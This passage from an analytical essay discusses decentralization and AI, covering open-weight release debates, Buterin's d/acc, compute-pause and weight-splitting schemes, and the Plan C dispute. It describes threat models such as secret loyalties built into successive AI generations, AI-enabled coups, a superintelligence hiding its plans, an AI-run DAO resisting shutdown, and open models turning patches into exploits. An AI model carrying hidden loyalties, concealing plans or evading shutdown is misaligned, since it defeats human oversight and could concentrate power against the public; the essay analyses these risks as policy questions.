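Buterin wanted systems to have no sensitive point that is easy to attack. A closed model has an obvious one, the company that controls it. A government can order the company to alter or withdraw the model, and anyone who can threaten the right executives can make it do the same. An open-weight model has no such point once enough people have copies. For example, raiding the offices of Moonshot, which develops Kimi, would not remove the model from anyone else's computers.

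For the same reason, nobody can undo a release. If a closed model turns out to help people build weapons, the company can retrain it or turn it off. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that no lab can enforce restrictions on a model after people have downloaded it. It reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused no tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military uses. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that its successor, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

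Releasing a model openly makes it harder to attack but may help people attack everything else. Buterin's 2017 definition covers only the system itself, so under it the release would count as a pure gain.

### The dispute over open weights

In 2026, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, signed an open letter supporting open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, explains that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, because the owner of a closed model can restrict it at any time. If the economy comes to depend on AI, Alexander wrote, this difference could be like the one between free farmers and serfs. Supporters add that criminals will get open models regardless of the law, so honest people should have them for defence.

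The case against open-weight models is that anyone can retrain a downloaded model to hack or to give advice on biological weapons, however carefully its developer trained it to refuse. Alexander found nobody who admitted to leading this side. Anthropic, the most notable company missing from the letter, said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", which doesn't settle what should happen to models that do.

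Both the benefit and the danger depend on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Moonshot had announced the model eleven days before that, and until the weights came out, people could use it only through Moonshot's own services, as if it were a closed model.

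The lag seems to be longer on hacking. Barry estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026, before Kimi's weights were public, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had put the lag at four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. There is no sign of the same narrowing on general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The same page includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for home computers catch up with the leaders within a year. That estimate is a better guide to what people can run without depending on a hosting company.

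Alexander himself is neutral, mainly for tactical reasons. He doubts that open weights can last, but he thinks governments hate preparing for disasters and readily react to them. He expects that criminals will use open models for expensive hacks, or somebody will kill two people with an anthrax letter that would otherwise have killed one, and that a ban will follow long before anything worse happens. He therefore thinks people worried about AI should save their political influence for dangers that would give no warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its plans until it is ready to act. If an open model turned against people by itself, he expects that safe closed models, if companies manage to build them, would have had about six months to prepare, or about half that on Raschka's measure.

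He concedes that, because bioterrorism is so rare, AI might go from doubling the effect of an attack to multiplying it by a thousand before anyone tried one. Another weakness is that attackers would keep the models already available when a ban took effect. The ban could still stop the release of stronger ones, which may be enough if the early disasters involve weak models.

### Rulers who need fewer people

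Alexander's worry about serfdom concerns companies and their customers. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin had a similar worry about governments, and argued that AI could remove two old limits on their power. One is the ruler's limited attention, which he illustrated with a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". The ruler of a large empire could not watch everyone and had to rely on local agents, who diluted his orders. Modern transport had already made distance less of a limit, and Buterin thought this was partly responsible for the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. If AI interprets the results of mass surveillance, attention may stop being a limit too.

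The other limit is that rulers need many people to cooperate. Buterin credited people who did not follow orders with preventing nuclear wars and letting the Berlin Wall open. An army of robots would have no such people. He illustrated the danger with OpenAI, which at the time served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees. He feared that the same management methods would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, keep tight control of a whole country. Such a regime might last forever, because its opponents would have no remote place left to regroup.

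The comparison is loose. OpenAI's customers wanted its product, whereas people living under a dictatorship may resist or sabotage it. The 500 employees also depended on many others who made the chips and ran the data centres. But the argument still casts doubt on the barriers to collusion that Buterin described in 2020, such as the risk of exposure, because those barriers work only if the plotters have to involve other people.

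*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. It assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey one person. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, until some of these systems were running military robots. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to design weapons or take over other people's robots. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

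Forethought considers the risk much higher if a single project builds the most advanced AI, but still serious if several do. It recommends that companies share their systems' capabilities with several independent groups and have their models checked for secret loyalties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one provider and let nobody direct enough of it to stage a coup.

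Those last two rules deal with different problems. If one supplier has hidden a loyalty in its model, robots from other suppliers could still resist. But having ten suppliers gives no protection when all the robots take orders from the same general. Having several suppliers would also protect less against hidden loyalties if they had all started from one open-weight model that already contained the loyalty.

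Open weights give outsiders something close to the best public models, which makes it harder for a few people to have exclusive access. However, Raschka's figures leave out companies' unreleased models, so open models may be further behind than the figures show. Forethought also expects a leading project to pull far ahead once AI can do AI research better than people. A three-month lag would then mean a much larger difference in power than it does now.

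### Blockchains, professions and the state

*Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) proposes blockchains as a remedy. It would put AI projects under decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members vote through programs on a blockchain. The paper cites the 4,000 Google employees whose 2018 petition against military work persuaded the company to give up a contract. The employees had no formal vote, so management could change its mind at any time, whereas the members of a DAO could make a decision binding.

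Clifton and colleagues concluded that decentralization can reduce some risks of AI but adds others. One person can open many accounts and outvote everyone else. If members must know about a dangerous discovery to vote on it, any of them can leak it. Large groups often fail to act even when they know the solution, as with climate change. An AI system that ran a DAO without people could earn its own money and would be hard to shut down. Clifton and both colleagues worked for Algovera, which funds AI research through blockchains and also funded the paper, so their frankness about the drawbacks is to their credit.

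*Counterweights and Complementarities* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as a centralizing force, because few companies have the data and computing power to train large models, and presents blockchains as a counterweight. It adds that using a blockchain does not guarantee decentralization, which depends on how people design and govern the system. Even a well-governed blockchain would not remove the main obstacle, the cost of training, because a shared record does not make chips cheaper. The paper cites a reported cost of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, a model from 2023. Its proposal that governments pay for open models addresses this cost more directly.

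Alex Chalmers has a related objection to community-owned AI, which groups such as the AI Now Institute favour. In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, he asks who would count as the community and what would stop well-organized activists from taking it over. He also argues that changing who owns AI does not decentralize its production if the work requires huge shared facilities. *The concentration of power in AI labs*, a blog post about the essay, summarizes his view that decentralization works only inside a framework that can coordinate local groups, set boundaries and step in when things go wrong.

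Chalmers takes his model from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities share fisheries, forests and water. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations divide up the water within each canal, and disputes between them go to a tribunal that has met in Valencia every Thursday for at least five centuries. Chalmers would similarly leave most decisions about AI to the people who use it. Oncologists would set the rules for AI in cancer medicine, because they learn what matters by working with it. States, alone or together, would handle the few problems too big for such groups, including securing the weights of the most advanced models and limiting dangerous capabilities.

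He admits that a few companies would still control the most powerful models, but they would have to satisfy more people. A medical board could refuse to certify clinics that use unsafe tools, and an insurer could charge those clinics more. One reader of the essay replied that professions have interests of their own, and that taxi drivers might call driverless cars unsafe to protect their jobs. The checks also work only on people who have a licence, an insurance policy or a contract to lose. They could restrain a company that sells a closed model to hospitals, but not a criminal who has downloaded a model's weights. The state would still have to decide which weights people may publish.

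## Decentralization in Buterin's defensive acceleration (d/acc)

In October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin replied the next month in the essay that also warned of rulers who would need fewer people. He agreed that technology had done enormous good, but he wanted people to choose which kinds to speed up. He named his position d/acc, after e/acc ("effective accelerationism"), a movement for rapid progress in general. The best-known advocate of e/acc is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos". The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, the last meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others.

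In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin summarised the programme as building technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, without giving more power to central authorities.

### Four fields of defence

Physical defence protects people from large-scale destruction. Buterin thought sturdy infrastructure was more underrated than missile shields, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. Biological defence includes cleaner indoor air, faster tests, and vaccines that laboratories anywhere could make from open instructions. The other two fields, cyber defence and info defence, both concern information. Cyber defence covers attacks where reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, such as a break-in to a digital wallet, while info defence covers cases where they often cannot, such as the spread of a disputed claim. One of Buterin's favourite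 examples of info defence was Community Notes, a system on Twitter that favours corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum.

In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters already slow the virus, pocket testers detect it in a single breath, and about 60 percent of people follow their tester's instructions to wear a mask or stay home. The outbreak ends in two months. An example with invented numbers illustrates how these measures combine. If each infected person would normally infect three others and 60 percent of people stopped passing the virus on, each case would still lead to 1.2 more, and the outbreak would grow. If filters had already reduced the number of infections per person from three to two, each case would lead to 0.8 more, and the outbreak would die out.

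Buterin also claimed that free institutions last where defence is easy. His examples were Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where mountains helped people stay outside the reach of states. He saw the opposite on the open Eurasian steppe. He expected a war of all against all where defence is hard, followed by rule by the strongest. These cases are hand-picked, and Buterin himself gave a counterexample when he wrote that he did not want defence like that of medieval lords and castles. Castles made defence easy, but only for people who could afford one. The claim is more plausible for defences such as air filters, which most people can buy and nobody can use to rule their neighbours.

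Buterin also had a practical reason for preferring tools to collective decisions. He had advised Gitcoin, which funds public projects on Ethereum with a formula that rewards support from many small donors. After some of the money went to Twitter influencers, he proposed letting people pay $1 to reduce a project's funding. Many participants hated this. He concluded that groups without a central authority find it much harder to respond to harm than to reward good work. Better defences would leave these groups with fewer decisions to make about responding to harm.

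### Removing one element at a time

Buterin tested the programme by dropping each element in turn.

Without defence, d/acc becomes a decentralized version of e/acc. Buterin thought this version might prevent dictatorship by whichever group its supporters feared. But he also thought that a world where attacking is easy would stay at constant risk of catastrophe, and that someone could offer protection and then rule permanently. He also objected to e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology, which he thought made sense only if the leading power would reliably be on the right side. He and Verdon debated d/acc and e/acc in April 2026.

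Without decentralization, safety depends on a central authority, which may be the source of the danger. Citing Covid as evidence, Buterin wrote that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Scientists still dispute the theory that the virus came from a laboratory, so the WHO example is stronger. It resembles a common mode failure, because many health agencies relied on the same advice.

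Buterin's polls in 2023 suggested that many people shared his distrust. In nine polls across three platforms, he asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or controlled by one group with a ten-year head start. The group was a company, a government or an international body, depending on the poll. A majority chose delay in every poll, and by at least two to one in seven. The samples were small, though, and probably made up mostly of people who already followed him.

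Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of new technology, and whoever secretly keeps developing it gets ahead. Buterin conceded that restraint sometimes works, as with nuclear non-proliferation, but he thought it could not work forever. Non-proliferation has held fairly well for more than half a century, which would be long enough for many purposes.

### What carried over from 2017

Buterin was concerned with the attacker's advantage both in 2017 and in d/acc. In 2017, his answer was to split one big target into ten small ones, as in his example of the buildings. In d/acc, he wanted to make the targets themselves harder to attack. He also still distrusted small groups that coordinate in private. OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him when employees threatened to leave. Buterin complained that too many plans to save the world gave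 a few people "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they would use it wisely.

Buterin had also learned from Ethereum that a balance among rivals lasts only if people work to maintain it. He pointed out that Prysm's share of Ethereum's consensus clients had fallen from above 70 percent to under 45 only because people worked to reduce it. He expected less stability from the balance some people hope for in AI, where many competing systems keep one another in check, if those systems were superintelligent, since the strongest might improve itself and get far ahead of the others.

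The main change in d/acc is that Buterin also wanted to protect outsiders from harm, which attack resistance in his 2017 essay did not cover. Whether to release an open-weight model therefore also depends on whether the release would help attackers or defenders more.

Buterin did not base d/acc on the three axes. He named two of them once in *d/acc*, when he described Gitcoin's funding method as an attempt to be "(architecturally and politically) decentralized". He did not mention the logical axis or the 2017 essay there. Elsewhere, he mostly used "decentralized" in the political sense.

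He also acknowledged a funding problem. Companies often profit from the points of control that d/acc is meant to remove, and the leading projects in most of its fields are proprietary. One of his remedies is deep funding, in which jurors compare two projects at a time and judge which contributed more to a third. AI models, which anyone can submit, extend these judgements to thousands of other pairs, and the method uses the mix of models that best fits the jurors' answers. Open competition should reduce the influence of any one model's bias, but it helps less if the models make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found many do.

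### If superintelligence is only a few years away

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI safety. They argued that building all these defences might take half a century, whereas AI might match people in three years and far surpass them in another three. If so, they said, strict laws are also needed to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin conceded that he had offered no specific plan for this in 2023, and in *d/acc* he asked what he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence might be five years away.

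Buterin distrusted rules that fit only current conditions. California's bill SB-1047 would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for $6 million. He also expected governments to exempt their own militaries, which he considered the most likely source of a disaster.

Buterin's first choice was therefore liability, which lets people sue whoever caused them harm. If users were liable, they would prefer AI that follows their intentions to AI that acts on its own. Many users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also make the companies that build or host models liable, on the principle that people who keep control of a system should carry some responsibility for it. He also made a less common proposal, to hold the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks liable. This would speed up defence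 by giving a power company, for example, a reason to secure its computers.

Buterin conceded that liability does not apply to militaries. It also gives less protection against the worst outcomes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

### A pause that needs three signatures

Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years if he became convinced that liability was too weak. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, would contain a secure chip that let it run only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work on every device, so the bodies could not authorize one data centre without authorizing all the others. Buterin hoped this would prevent exemptions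 for armies.

This analysis and the later uses of the 2017 terms in this section are this reference's own. The scheme is politically decentralized to a degree, since three bodies share control, but it is logically centralized, because every machine depends on the same signal. If a broken cable split the world in two, with the bodies on different sides, neither half could collect all three signatures, and all the industrial machines would stop within about a week.

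Suppose each body independently fails to sign in 1 percent of weeks, because of a strike or a technical fault. The machines would halt in 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent, of weeks, which is once or twice a year. If any two signatures were enough, they would halt in about 0.03 percent of weeks, or once in 64 years. But somebody who wanted to keep the machines running through an emergency would have to capture two bodies instead of three. If each body had an independent 10 percent chance of giving in, that person would succeed 2.8 percent of the time under the two-signature rule and 0.1 percent under Buterin's three-signature rule.

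Buterin's rule therefore gives up fault tolerance to make it harder to keep dangerous machines running. It also lets any one body halt the machines, so a body could refuse to sign until it got a concession unrelated to safety. The bodies could avoid accidental halts by signing several weeks in advance, but then a deliberate pause would start later.

The pause creates another risk by requiring all industrial AI hardware to have a built-in off switch. In 2017, Buterin listed such a switch as one of the dangers of mining machines. A flaw shared by the chips might let an attacker shut them all down, or let their owners ignore the signal.

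Existing machines would need to be replaced or controlled in some other way. Tools for checking what data centres are computing are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) by David (in Somerville), who is not an expert and used AI for much of the research. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting the centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

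Even a successful pause would only provide more time. Buterin called both of his proposals temporary, because within five years a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer can do today.

### Whether defence can win

Buterin named a defence for each way in which AI might take over: cyber defence would protect against hacking, biological defence against an engineered plague, and info defence against manipulation. But a system much cleverer than people might find a route that is not on the list. In *AI #197*, written after a series of advances in codebreaking, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made this point about AI in general. He called it a bad premise that AI will do only a certain list of things, and added that some new abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. A lead gives defenders time to repair weaknesses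 before others can exploit them, so spreading the best models widely could make defence harder. But a lead helps only if the leader shares its discoveries and does not use them to attack.

Defence also has better prospects in some fields than in others. In Buterin's imagined pandemic, 60 percent cooperation is enough. Even 99 percent may not be enough to protect a computer network, because a hacker may need only one unprotected computer to enter it. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) regards the difficulty of defence as recurring, since deeper understanding of the world keeps giving people more power to damage it.

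In 2023, Buterin wrote that somebody would eventually build a superintelligent AI unless a world government stopped every small group with a few computers from doing so, and that people using tools by hand could not match it. His long-term answer was to connect human brains ever more closely with machines so that people would be part of the superintelligence, and defence would need to last until then.

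### Forcing technology to spread

In his December 2025 essay "Balance of Power", Buterin discussed institutions that grow too powerful for others to restrain. His remedies included mandatory diffusion and adversarial interoperability. Mandatory diffusion means rules that force technology to spread beyond its developer. Adversarial interoperability means making a product, such as an unofficial app for a social network, that works with a dominant company's product without that company's permission.

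Both would weaken the link between architectural and political centralization. The forum users in the 2017 essay could restrain the owners only by threatening to leave together. With an unofficial app, each user could stay and still avoid some of the owners' decisions, at least until the owners blocked the app. Diffusion, like the release of open weights, also gives attackers the technology, so it depends on the defences succeeding.

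### The dispute over Plan C

In autumn 2026, Buterin applied these ideas to a dispute about whether people worried about AI should help build it. SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") is the idea that employees who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign and warn the media and governments. Scott Alexander opposed it in his post "Against SURA". Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledged in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supported a global pause, which he called Plan A. But Alexander wanted to keep a fallback, Plan C.

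Buterin summarized Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*, published on 28 November 2026. Under this plan, companies that take alignment (making AI act according to human values) seriously would race to widen their lead over those that do not. Just before AI became dangerously superintelligent, they would agree among themselves to pause and work only on making one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before the less careful companies caught up.

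Buterin replied with an argument from Alexander's earlier writing. Alexander had distinguished asymmetric weapons such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Buterin considered Plan C the opposite of an asymmetric weapon, because any company convinced of its own goodness could use the same reasoning to race ahead. He thought the plan was in practice equivalent to the openly nationalist case for American dominance, and he blamed a shift from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

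He also had more practical doubts about Plan C, which he said assumes that people can align a powerful system, separate its abilities from its safety, and keep control of it in a high-pressure race, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). If several companies followed the plan, each might see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. The companies' schemes for sharing the gains could also leave most people outside the company's country with no legally binding claim to them, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

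The worry about coordination seems justified. If three companies each independently had an 80 percent chance of keeping a promise to pause, all three would keep it only about half the time. But the charge that Plan C is the same as a race for dominance is overstated, because a company seeking dominance would have no reason to stop before the finish.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply. Alexander wrote that his first choice had always been a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree, but he rejected asking the better side to surrender if bargaining failed. He would not want Ukraine to give up in a war he wished had never started, or one country to destroy its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

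Pace answered with his own comparisons. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asked whether a government that stopped the cartels should then reward the citizens or arrest them too. The two sets of comparisons differ on whether the careful party increases the danger by taking part. A country's existing weapons may deter an attack, but a safety-minded company that builds superintelligence could cause the disaster itself. Whether people should join such a company depends on how much safer it is than its rivals and how much its participation speeds up all of them.

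In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposed a middle course between racing and surrender. A company would stop its most advanced training by itself, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed, which would limit its losses. Irving argued that it is not always easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.

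### Dividing a model between countries

As his main alternative to Plan C, Buterin again proposed spreading defensive tools so widely that nobody has a decisive advantage. He sympathized with open-weight companies in China and elsewhere, partly because they reduce dependence on a few closed companies. He suggested that employees who did not want to resign publicly either leave quietly or do work devoted entirely to social benefit.

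He also proposed a "transparent sandbox", in which several jurisdictions would each physically hold part of a model's weights, so that no organization could easily control the whole set. Buterin had asked in the same essay how he would approach safety if he worried more about superintelligence and opposed open weights. The sandbox fits that position better than his own, because a model's weights cannot be both divided between countries and published for anyone to download.

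The sandbox follows a similar logic to the three-signature pause. Control of the weights is politically decentralized, but if the model needs every part to run, it is logically centralized, and neither half would work if the system were cut in two. A thief would have to rob every site, but a saboteur could stop the model by disabling any one of them. With five sites that each had an independent 1 percent chance of being offline, the model would be unavailable about 4.9 percent of the time.

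Dividing the weights would not by itself determine who may use the model or for what. A company that sent the model all its requests and received all the answers could still gain most of the power, unless the other jurisdictions could see the requests and refuse to run them. The developer could also defeat the scheme by keeping a complete copy made before the division, so the jurisdictions would have to divide the weights, or at least supervise them, from the start of training.
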